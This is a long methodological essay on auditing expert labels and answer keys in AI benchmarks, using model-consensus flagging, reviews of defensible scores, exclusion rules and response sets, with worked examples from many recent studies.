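The best expert can also look like the worst by catching flaws that the others miss. If one expert finds 80% of hidden flaws and two others find 40% each, a set of 200 such proofs will contain about three in which only the better expert spots the flaw. In the running example, a single zero reduced C's correlation from 0.98 to 0.47, though the effect would be smaller with 200 answers. Excluding such an expert would raise agreement but make the reference scores worse.

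Someone should therefore look at the answer again before changing or removing a flagged score. Klie and colleagues observe that it is often much easier to decide whether a label is wrong than to settle on a single true one. If C can point to a false step in the sixth answer, A and B can check that step without having to agree on how to score the rest of the proof.

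## Using AI models to find errors in expert labels

Statistical tests on human scores have little power when only one or two experts have scored each answer, but AI models can supply extra scores cheaply. In consensus flagging, experts re-examine only the items on which several models agree with one another and disagree with the human label:

1. Several models, preferably from different companies, score every answer independently. If the benchmark has an answer key, they answer the questions instead.
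2. A program flags each item on which the models agree with one another but contradict the human label.
3. Experts re-examine the flagged items and decide whether the label is wrong.

When questions have an answer key, models agree if they choose the same option. Graded scores need a looser rule, such as flagging an answer if all the models' scores are within a point of each other and at least two points from the expert's. AI graders differ a lot in severity, so researchers should correct for this before flagging answers. Otherwise a panel of strict models will flag many expert scores just for being generous.

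The models must not see the expert score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) argues that an earlier score can compromise a model's independence. Software can also leak the label. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* that their audit tool at first filled in model answers from the answer key. When they fixed this, the number of unanimous conflicts with the key rose elevenfold.

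### Labour saved and errors missed

Suppose experts have marked 1,000 answers as pass or fail, 50 of these labels are wrong, and three models are each right 90% of the time. If all errors are independent, the chance that all three models contradict a wrong label is the chance that all three are right, which is 0.9³, or 73%. The chance that they all contradict a correct label is the chance that all three are wrong, which is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If experts re-examine only the answers where all three models contradict the label, they check about 37 answers and find about 36 of the 50 errors. Re-examining 37 answers chosen at random would find about two.

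Shared errors change these results:

| Errors | Answers to re-examine | Wrong labels found | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 37 | 36 | 14 |
| All three models misjudge the same 5% of answers | 88 | 40 | 10 |
| The models also misjudge the answers behind half of the wrong labels | 19 | 18 | 32 |

If the models share errors only with each other, more than half of the flags are false alarms, but checking the flags is still far less work for the experts than rescoring everything. Errors that the models share with the experts are worse, for example because both overlook the same kind of gap in a fluent proof. The audit then misses almost two thirds of the wrong labels, even though 18 of 19 flags are right.

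Using a model to find likely errors saves the most work when errors are rare. Reviewers who rescore every answer must check an average of 20 to find one error if 5% of labels are wrong, but fewer than three if 40% are. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the examples in two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. Directing reviewers to likely errors still saved work there, but fixing every error in such data requires reviewing at least that share of the examples.

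AI models often make the same errors. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three small models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% if their answers had been unrelated. The researchers therefore treat the 134 questions on which the models unanimously contradicted the answer key as candidates for human review rather than as confirmed errors in the key.

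*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) uses simple algebra to explain why agreement between models can't reveal an error they share. Each model's score is the sum of the true score, an error that all the models share, and an error of its own. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the first two terms, so agreement depends only on the models' separate errors.

Gun also measured shared errors on real data. Four models read passages from 15,600 annual reports of US companies and recorded whether each report disclosed a numerical limit in a loan agreement, such as a maximum debt ratio. Other models then read a sample of the reports in full. About 5% of the sampled reports in which all four models had found no limit did contain one. All 16 of these misses came from rules the four models shared, such as which passages they were given. Models that grade answers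 with the same vague rubric, or that are all missing the same attachment, could miss errors in the same way.

### Answer keys and software tests

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 5,406 questions. On 69 of them, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different answer for the other.

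Reviewers therefore had to check only 1.3% of the questions, and at least 91% of the flags were right. But the method flagged only 34 of the 85 keys that experts had already corrected for MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated version of the test. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper behind MMLU-Redux, estimates that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Requiring agreement from ten models instead of all 12 would catch more wrong keys but also raise more false alarms.

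Disagreement among the models tends to reveal ambiguous or flawed questions rather than wrong keys. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing how 12 models had answered them. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then rechecked every objection. On 94 questions, no model had matched the key and at least eight had agreed on another answer. Objections held up for 59 of these. The four leading models had disagreed on another 445 questions. Objections held up for 60 of those, but only four of the keys were simply wrong, while 39 of the questions were ambiguous or flawed. Since the auditor was also a model, it may share some of the 12 models' mistakes.

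Correcting the answer keys doesn't always change how models rank. Removing all 125 faulty medical questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. But according to Stanford AI Lab, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after a revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which up to 5% of questions are flawed.

Unanimity is much less reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI-generated answers to each question with the official key on several medical tests. On three of the tests, 13–22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 79% on MedXpertQA, which is harder. Some of the keys may be wrong, but on a test like MedXpertQA, most unanimous objections to the key would probably waste the experts' time. Telling the models to argue the opposite side overturned none of 746 unanimous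 answers. Giving them retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14–27% of the wrong ones and 3–6% of the correct ones.

Experts can spend a lot of time checking false flags. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses a widely shared analysis in which Claude Opus 5.5 supposedly found 872 major errors in published papers. An astrophysicist looked at a few of them and quickly rejected some. One supposed error was at most a generous description of how well simulations matched observations. Durrett complains that experts ended up correcting the AI's errors instead of the AI correcting theirs. Only a few claims were checked, so the overall share of false alarms is unknown.

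Models can also look for faults directly instead of voting. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model has to change a software project so that it passes hidden tests. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways:

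| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigated, a researcher decided | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers reviewed each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both figures leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed. The reviews differed most on tests that were too weak and let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. Such faults may be harder to notice because a wrongly accepted solution looks like a success.

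The MMLU and SWE-Bench Pro audits examined answer keys or tests, which reviewers can often show to be wrong. It is harder to show that an expert was wrong to give an essay a score of 4.

### Rubric judgments

Models and experts often disagree on graded answers, and it is often unclear who is right. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models graded about 1,000 short answers, and a score of at least 3 counted as a pass. Each model disagreed with the human verdict on 154 to 169 answers. All three disagreed with it on the same 89 answers, whereas unrelated errors would have coincided on only about four. The paper counts all 89 as model errors, but wrong human scores or borderline answers would produce the same pattern.

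*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence because it compares three models with three experts. Financial analysts with about ten years of experience judged whether AI-written reports met yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro judged the same 4,052 items.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split |
|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous (3,436 items) | 2,867 (83.4%) | 569 (16.6%) |
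| Models split (616 items) | 245 (39.8%) | 371 (60.2%) |

The analysts were more than three times as likely to disagree with each other on items where the models also disagreed. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful sign that a criterion is unclear or an answer is borderline. But 569 of the analysts' 940 disagreements were on items where the models were unanimous, so reviewing only the items the models disagreed on would miss most of them.

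When the analysts and the models were each unanimous, the two groups gave opposite verdicts on 38 items, or 1.3%. A benchmark with one analyst per item would have many more contradictions to review. On another 569 items, the models were unanimous but the analysts were split, so the models contradicted one or two of the three analysts. Including the 38 items, the models would have unanimously contradicted a single analyst on about 230 to 420 items on average. Many of these would be judgment calls rather than slips, since the analysts disagreed with each other on most of them.

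*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well model agreement can replace human labels for yes-or-no criteria. Two people had labelled 506 judgments and settled their differences by discussion. When four models all agreed, they matched the human label 96.6% of the time. When the models disagreed, a majority vote matched it only 69.5% of the time. The researchers then had two more models read the first four models' reasons and decide, and kept an item only if these two agreed. This raised the match to 85.4%.

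Researchers used AI models to build a benchmark of 3,486 judgments. First, four models judged all the criteria for an answer together, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which the models agreed. The models then judged each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the item went into an easy set. Otherwise, two arbitrating models decided, and the item went into a hard set if they agreed and was dropped if they didn't. In a final check on 160 items, people agreed with 85% of the labels, so roughly 15% may be wrong.

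### How filtering favours similar graders

Using models to send labels back to experts is safer than deleting the labels that the models reject, because deletion favors graders that make the same mistakes as the models. Suppose that all 1,000 expert labels are correct and that a filter model misjudges 100 answers. Dropping every answer on which the filter disagrees with the expert leaves 900, on which the filter itself would score 100%. Now take two graders that each misjudge 100 of the original 1,000 answers. If half of the first grader's errors are also the filter's, it misjudges only 50 of the remaining 900 and appears 94.4% accurate. If the second grader's errors are unrelated to the filter's, it misjudges 90 of the 900 and appears 90% accurate, even though both graders were equally accurate on the original set.

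*RUBRICEVAL* may have this problem. OpenAI's o3 was one of the two arbitrating models behind Pan and colleagues' hard set, and it also has the highest accuracy on that set. With both verdicts weighted equally, o3 scores 84.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%. Part of o3's lead may be real, since it was also the best single judge on the disputed human-labelled items, but accuracy on the hard set isn't enough to tell how large that part is.

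Filtering can also change what a benchmark measures. Luan and colleagues kept a criterion only if their three models agreed on it for all ten reports about the same question, which left 3,687 of 14,450 criteria. Repeated runs of the same model gave different verdicts most often on criteria about insight, so the filter probably removed a larger share of these criteria than of others, even though analysts may think insight is what makes a report worth reading.

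Rewriting the rubric until the models agree isn't a safe alternative either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim had five models score texts, found the parts of the rubric where the models disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts more clearly. As a control, they made the same kind of edits to randomly chosen parts. They never used human labels to choose or make the edits.

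On SummEval, the set of news summaries that Narayanan also used, the targeted edits raised Krippendorff's alpha among the models by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). The models' rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021), so any improvement was probably small. On medical conversations and general chat, neither agreement among the models nor their agreement with the experts improved by the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. The models may have converged on a reading of the rubric that the experts didn't share. Experts who wrote or understand the rubric can reject such a reading in a calibration round, but Han and Kim's procedure had nobody to do so.

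### Dependence on a correct reference answer

A panel of models can be unanimous and wrong because none of them can solve the problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined this with BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions for which professionals wrote reference answers. Experts marked 1,200 AI responses to these questions and to 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Several models then judged the responses with different reference answers in the prompt. The table shows agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) on questions that GPT-4o could answer, split by whether the judging model could also answer them.

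| Reference answer in the prompt | Judge could answer the question | Judge could not |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A correct reference answer recovered much of the lost agreement, while a wrong one made even capable judges unreliable. This is a serious danger for consensus flagging, because if every model gets the same wrong reference, all of them may contradict an expert who is right or confirm one who made the same mistake. Wrong references aren't rare. Krumdick and colleagues found faults in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions.

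The judges in that study were GPT-4o and smaller models, all now far behind the best. Findings about language models also tend to go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 such findings and found that most had weakened or disappeared within 15 months of publication. The dependence on references should shrink as models learn to solve more of the questions themselves.

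As of November 2026, AI judges still rejected correct answers on some tasks. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), models judged answers about statistics drawn from many papers on perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Claude Opus had a kappa of 0.56 and rejected 31% of correct answers. Giving the judges eight relevant passages couldn't solve this, because a median over a whole literature can't be calculated from eight passages. A more capable model would lack the same data. Before relying on a panel of models, researchers should check whether the models can solve the task with the information they get.

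### Experts who see a model's score

Experts who know the models' scores may follow them, and then the second human score is no longer independent. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how experts use AI scores and reasons. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 teaching videos without help, scoring ten qualities from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points, leaving 26 valid planted errors. The experts knew that the AI judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

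The experts clearly disagreed with the planted wrong scores 44% of the time, and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They seldom revised their own scores, whether the AI score was planted (21% of cases) or correct (17%). Of the revisions on planted errors, 17% moved toward the wrong score. Scoring blind first may have protected the experts, because they already had an opinion to defend. Someone who sees the AI score first might follow it more often.

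After the experts saw the AI's scores, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI judge helps experts reach consistent judgments, but no group rescored the videos without AI help, so a second look alone might explain part of the increase. Even if the AI caused all of it, the experts may just have conformed to the AI's scores. Their average error also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but this was measured against reference scores set by a researcher who had used the AI's comments. The error fell by only 0.08 to 0.10 points when measured against averages or medians of the experts' blind scores.

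The AI judge caught mistakes that the experts had missed. One video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Because they all missed the error, comparing their scores could not have revealed it.

How much people correct an AI also depends on their attitude to it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked data an AI had extracted from emissions tables. Those who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Sceptics changed more entries that were already right, but were more accurate overall.

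Experts who re-examine flagged answers should score them again before they see the models' output. OpenAI's engineers did this on SWE-Bench Pro, forming their own judgment before they read the automated analysis. The flag is also a hint, because reviewers who get only flagged answers know that each label is suspect. Mixing in randomly chosen unflagged answers removes that hint and provides an estimate of how many errors the flags missed.

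In the earlier example, where the models misjudged half of the answers that had wrong labels, 32 wrong labels remained among 981 unflagged answers. A random sample of 100 would contain about three of them, giving a 95% interval of roughly 1–9% for the remaining error rate. This would show that errors remain, but not how many. Reviewers will find these errors only if they don't repeat the first experts' mistakes, so different people should do the check, with time to work through each answer in detail.

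## What to do with flagged scores and scorers

A flag shows only that a score or an expert looks unusual. The organisers still have to decide which reference score the answer should get and whether to keep the expert's other scores.

### Options for a single answer

In the running example, A and B gave the sixth answer a 6 and C gave it a 0. If C's zero was a slip, the options have these results:

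| Option | Reference score for answer 6 |
|---|---|
| Average all three scores | 4 |
| Take the median | 6 |
| Ask C to score the answer again, then average | 6 |
| Adjudicate by discussion | 6 |
| Bring in a further expert, who gives a 6 | 6 if that expert decides, 4.5 as the average of four scores |
| Drop C's zero | 6 |
| Drop all of C's scores | 6, with lower reference scores for answers 2 to 5 |
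| Drop the answer | none |
| Keep the whole distribution | 6 with a weight of two thirds, 0 with a weight of one third |

If C instead found a fatal flaw that A and B had missed, the right score is 0. But the median is still 6, and so is the average, whether we drop only C's zero or all of C's scores. The reference score can become 0 only if somebody rereads the answer.

The average of 4 is wrong whether the correct score is 0 or 6, but it is not a much worse guess than 6. In the earlier example about hidden flaws, a lone zero was right 44% of the time. If the correct score is 6 the rest of the time, a reference score of 4 is off by 2.9 points on average and a reference score of 6 is off by 2.6. Both errors are large enough to justify a second look.

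Dropping all of C's scores also changes the reference scores of answers that nobody had flagged. C is lenient, so the reference scores for answers 2 to 5 fall by a third to half a point. Dropping only C's zero creates a small inconsistency, because the sixth answer's score then comes from A and B alone while the other scores still include C's leniency. A severity correction would fix this.

### Averages, medians and closest pairs

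Large benchmarks often need a rule that works without case-by-case review. Suppose that the experts' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The typical error of the reference score is then:

| Rule | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| One expert's score | 1.00 |
| Average of two | 0.71 |
| Average of three | 0.58 |
| Median of three | 0.67 |
| Average of the two closest scores out of three | 0.80 |

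Discarding the score furthest from the other two is worse here than asking only two experts, because two scores are often close together by luck and the third contains as much information as either of them.

Slips affect the median less than the average. If one of three scores is six points too low, the average falls by two points and the median by only about half a point. Under the same assumptions, the median has the lower mean squared error once more than about 1% of scores contain such a slip.

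If only two experts scored an answer, the median does not protect against an outlying score, because the median of two scores is their average. For example, the median of 6 and 0 is 3. A third expert can help, preferably by scoring the answer before seeing the other two scores. The organisers should also keep all the original scores so that they can still calculate reliability.

### Asking whether a score is defensible

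Two experts who score the same answer independently will often differ by a point without either being wrong. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) uses a review that leaves such differences alone. The benchmark contains 210 responses that three AI agents wrote for 70 management consulting tasks. One former consultant scored each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria, gave written reasons, and answered about 15 yes-or-no questions about specific facts and figures.

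A reviewer from a separate pool of experts then asks whether each score is defensible given the rubric and the evidence, not whether the reviewer would have given the same score. The reviewer can take one of three actions:

- Confirm: the score and the reasons stand.
- Edit: the reviewer writes a replacement score with new reasons and a one-line explanation of the change.
- Return: the row has too many problems to repair, such as more than three wrong yes-or-no answers, a fabricated citation or missing scores.

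For each criterion, the reviewer checks that the expert's written reasons fit the rubric's description of the score given, that the score is consistent with the yes-or-no answers, and that the overall comment doesn't contradict it. The reviewer also works out the most important facts again, including the final answer and any trap hidden in the task, and opens cited sources to check that they support the claims.

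Reviewers check zeros first because a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0. Otherwise, the overall score is the average of the percentage of yes-or-no checks passed and the average criterion score as a percentage. A response that passes 80% of the checks and gets criterion scores of 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3 therefore has an overall score of 0. If the reviewer changes the 0 to a 1, the overall score becomes 83.3 and the response meets the benchmark's standard for acceptance. Reviewers typically make this change when an expert gives a 0, which the rubric reserves for fabricated data, but the expert's reasons mention several factual errors and no fabrication.

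In the running example, this review would probably leave B's 4 and C's 6 on the second answer unchanged. It would change C's zero on the sixth if C had written that the proof was nearly complete, and keep it if C had identified a false step. Written reasons let reviewers distinguish these cases, so they are worth collecting even though they take time.

The review does little to catch experts who are consistently harsh or lenient. An expert who always picks the most generous defensible score passes every check, so the reference score depends on which expert scored the response. Giving zeros more scrutiny than threes may also raise scores overall. Because reviewers see the first score, a high confirmation rate would not show that independent experts agree.

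### How filtering can mislead

Removing answers on which scorers disagree raises measured agreement even if the scores are worthless. Suppose two people give random scores from 0 to 7 without reading the answers. Their scores are within one point of each other on 34% of the answers, and their correlation is zero. If the organisers drop every answer with a larger gap, the correlation and quadratic-weighted kappa both rise to 0.93. Agreement should therefore be calculated from the unfiltered scores.

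Leaving out unclear cases can remove a large share of a study's data. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four models proposed experiments based on 200 sets of research papers, and an AI judge compared the proposals in pairs. Three computer science students also judged 90 of the pairs. The paper reports that the students' majority agreed with the AI judge 87.2% of the time, but this figure covers only 39 pairs. It leaves out 30 pairs on which the AI judge had no stable verdict when the order of the proposals was reversed, and another 21 on which the students had no clear majority. The AI judge and the students therefore agreed on a winner in 34 of the 90 pairs, or 38%. Leaving out pairs without a clear winner is reasonable, but the 87.2% figure does not measure how well the judge handles close comparisons.

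Dropping ambiguous answers can also change which grader looks best. Suppose 800 answers are clear and 200 are borderline, and experts have adjudicated the borderline ones.

| | Accuracy on clear answers | Accuracy on borderline answers | Accuracy on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader X | 95% | 65% | 89.0% |
| Grader Y | 93% | 85% | 91.4% |

Y is better on the full benchmark, but X wins if the organisers drop the borderline answers.

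The comparison is even harder to interpret if each grader is tested on different answers. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, compared six AI judges with human annotators who chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. When both the judge and the annotator picked a winner, agreement was 0.69 to 0.75. These figures cover 278 to 382 of the 600 human verdicts, depending on the judge, so a judge that declares a tie whenever a pair is difficult is tested on easier pairs.

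A worst-case calculation shows how much the dropped items could change a ranking. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the AI judge had no stable verdict on 250 of 1,200 pairs. Counting these as ties left the ranking of the four models unchanged. The researchers then awarded every unstable pair to the lower-ranked model. GPT-5.2's 90–38 lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 became a 90–110 loss, and third and fourth place also swapped, but the top two models stayed above the bottom two. The unstable pairs could therefore change the order within the top two and within the bottom two, but not which models were in each group.

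Removing experts also carries the risk that researchers will choose the exclusion that gives the result they want. Suppose researchers compare graders X and Y using six experts' scores, and X's lead against each expert's scores is 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4 points. The average is −0.2, so the graders are about level. Excluding the last expert puts X ahead by 0.6 points, while excluding the first puts Y ahead by 0.8. Researchers could probably find a plausible reason for either exclusion, and they may not notice that the result influenced their choice. Setting the exclusion rules in advance prevents this, as does leaving the decision to people who can't see the results.

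### Three studies that tested exclusions

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) kept exclusions separate from the results in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They had developed a new metric for rerankers (models that reorder search results) and tested whether it matched human preferences better than the standard metric. Annotators graded the top results from two rerankers without knowing which reranker had chosen them. In 185 comparisons, exactly one metric favoured the reranker that the annotators preferred. The new metric did so in 72.4% of these, against about 53% expected by chance.

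A separate team recruited the annotators and handled quality control behind an information barrier. It could exclude people only for reasons that involved neither metric, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with other annotators. Some comparisons included an off-topic document as an attention check, and the team voided any review in which the annotator gave that document credit. Both metrics rated these documents irrelevant, so voiding the reviews couldn't favour either one.

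The team excluded one annotator, who had completed 14 reviews. Putting these reviews back changes the result from 72.4% to 72.3%. A large change was unlikely, since the study had 933 other reviews, but the recalculation lets readers check the effect of the exclusion. The researchers also wrote the annotators' questions themselves, and the wording echoes criteria that the AI judge behind the new metric used, a problem that exclusion rules cannot correct.

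Casu and colleagues excluded one of their six scorers on less evidence. All six were colleagues who had volunteered, and they judged the same 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The excluded scorer agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). This is weak evidence of poor work, because someone always has the lowest agreement, and the 120 pairs came from only 20 prompts, so chance could explain much of the gap.

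The remaining five annotators still had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa was between 0.59 and 0.83. The annotators may therefore have had different ideas of how close two answers must be to count as a tie, and the excluded person may simply have used a different threshold. Casu and colleagues didn't ask for written reasons, which they acknowledge would have helped explain the disagreements. A rule for ties and a practice round might have improved agreement more than removing an annotator.

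On pairs where both the judge and the humans picked a winner, the same AI judge came first whether the researchers used five annotators, all six or the majority label. The middle of the ranking changed, which is unsurprising because even the top judge led the next by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the study's main accuracy measure, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.06. Excluding one annotator therefore matters little for the study's conclusion that the two types of judge are about equally accurate, but the exact order of the judges is not reliable.

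Wang and colleagues kept all three annotators and ran a leave-one-out analysis, recalculating the results with each annotator removed in turn. Agreement with the AI judge stayed between 86.7% and 87.2%, and the human ranking of the four models didn't change.

| Study | Exclusion | Reason | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | one annotator with 14 reviews | separate team applied rules that involved neither metric | 72.4% without the annotator, 72.3% with |
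| Casu and colleagues | one of six annotators | agreement of 0.49 against 0.56 | same top judge, different order in the middle |
| Wang and colleagues | each of three annotators in turn | sensitivity analysis | agreement of 86.7–87.2%, same ranking |

Leave-one-out analysis shows whether a result depends on a single person, but not whether the annotators were reliable. Alpha among the three students was only 0.238, but the ranking was stable because the models fell into two widely separated groups, with win rates of about 80% and 22% among the human verdicts. The analysis also cannot reveal a mistake that several annotators share.

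### Is disagreement noise or information?

All the methods so far are meant to produce one reference score per answer. This makes sense if each answer has a correct score and experts differ only because some of them made mistakes. In that case, keeping the full distribution of expert scores would preserve the mistakes and reward a grader for reproducing them.

Other researchers argue that many tasks have no single correct score. People may disagree about whether a comment is toxic because they come from different cultures, know different amounts of context or understand "toxic" differently. More careful scoring would not remove this disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a "perspectivist turn" in language research, in which researchers measure and preserve such disagreement.

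Guerdan and colleagues note that even one person may consider several ratings reasonable, so they recommend collecting response sets, in which annotators mark every such rating. Most studies instead use forced choice, which makes annotators pick one.

Take the second answer in the running example, to which A, B and C gave 5, 4 and 6. Suppose that A and B would each accept a 4 or a 5, while C would accept a 5 or a 6. The four ways to combine such ratings give different results:

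| Method | Based on | Result for answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common score | forced choice | three-way tie |
| Distribution of scores | forced choice | one third each for 4, 5 and 6 |
| All scores that at least half the experts accept | response sets | 4 and 5 |
| Share of experts who accept each score | response sets | 67% for 4, 100% for 5, 33% for 6 |

The response sets, unlike the forced choices, show that all three experts accept a 5. Collecting more forced choices wouldn't solve this, because forced choice gives the same 50–50 split whether half the experts accept only a pass and half accept only a fail, or every expert accepts both and picks one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the task has an option for every combination of acceptable scores, such as a "maybe" for answers that could reasonably pass or fail.

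Making experts choose between pass and fail on ambiguous answers can affect which grader looks better, because people and models may resolve the same ambiguity differently. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers could reasonably pass or fail, and that experts pass all 30 when they have to choose. Grader P fails these 30 but is right about the other 70, so it agrees with the experts 70% of the time. Grader Q passes the 30 but misjudges 14 of the clear answers, so it agrees 86% of the time. Forced choice favours Q, even though the experts would have considered all of P's verdicts reasonable.

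Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with several commercial models. Choosing a grader by forced-choice agreement could select one that performed about 30% worse than the best available. The clearest example is a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh out of eight, but Mistral Small was the best when judged against response sets.

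That reversal depends on an assumption, however, because the people who rated the comments had made only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often someone who didn't choose "toxic" would nevertheless have considered it a reasonable rating. An earlier version of the paper shows how much this matters. It compares decisions about which comments to filter out with the decisions that the human response sets would imply:

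| Assumed share who would also have accepted "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the better choice up to 20%, and Mistral Small is better from 30%. The example is therefore good evidence that forced choices aren't enough to pick a grader, but weak evidence that Mistral Small was the best one. Asking a sample of annotators for response sets would replace the assumption with a measurement.

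The earlier version also includes simulations that controlled the ambiguity and the annotators' mistakes. Going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of grader more than switching to a better agreement measure did. One rating per item with an option for ambiguous items worked as well as three without it. Annotators' random mistakes usually affected the choice of grader less than forced choice did, because the mistakes affected the comparison with every grader similarly. Making the task clearer can therefore be a cheaper improvement than adding experts.

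Response sets can also be too wide. An expert who accepts every score from 2 to 6 may be describing an ambiguous answer or avoiding a difficult decision, and a benchmark with many wide sets can't be used to distinguish good graders from mediocre ones. Anchor items with narrow, agreed score ranges would help to detect experts who accept too many scores.

The two views of disagreement are compatible if organisers first find out why the experts differ. They can correct a slip, and if the rubric is unclear, they can rewrite it and have experts rescore the affected answers. If experts have read the answer carefully, understand the rubric and still differ, the organisers can record the range of defensible scores. In their review, Asthana and colleagues accept that different scores can be defensible, but they keep only one in their data, so an AI grader that gives another defensible score appears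 to be wrong.

Estimating a distribution for each answer takes more experts than most benchmarks have. If three out of three experts pass an answer, the 95% interval for the share of all such experts who would pass it runs from 29% to 100%. Casu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each AI judge with every individual verdict instead of a combined label. A match counts as 1, a tie against a clear preference as one half and opposite preferences as 0, and the total is corrected for chance. This method keeps minority verdicts in the data without requiring a precise distribution for any single pair, but it also keeps any uncorrected mistakes.

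## Cross-validation: comparing expert scores with an independent alternative

Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that this weakens much of the evidence for AI graders. Researchers usually validate a grader by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, which only works if the human scores are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in language research that found vague instructions and criteria without clear definitions.

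A correlation between annotators' scores and AI graders' scores is hard to interpret when the two groups answered different questions, as happened with SummEval, a set of news summaries. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 with five summaries in front of them. Later studies used these ratings to test AI graders, but some gave the graders a different definition of fluency or none at all. They also had the graders judge summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that ranged from 1–3 to 1–100.

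One way to test expert scores is to compare them with an alternative score, which other people or another method produced without reference to the first. The comparison is only informative if the two scores have different errors. Suppose experts have marked 1,000 answers as pass or fail and 100 of the labels are wrong:

| Alternative score | Conflicts to review | Wrong expert labels found | Wrong expert labels missed |
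|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 10% of answers, independently | 180 | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong on 20% of answers, independently | 260 | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong on 10% of answers, half of them answers the experts also got wrong | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The third alternative agrees with the experts most often but finds the fewest errors in their scores. A mediocre alternative whose errors differ from the experts' is more useful than a better one that makes the same mistakes they do, though its disagreements with the experts take longer to review.

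Different alternatives have different blind spots:

| Alternative | Agreement supports | A conflict may mean | Errors both scores may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh expert panel | other experts can apply the rubric | different severity, or two readings of the rubric | a faulty rubric, habits of the profession |
| Another protocol | the result doesn't depend on how experts record their judgment | the protocols reward different qualities | gaps in the experts' knowledge |
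| Official marks open to appeal | the scores match a standard with real consequences | an error on either side, or an unwritten marking rule | generous marks that nobody contests |
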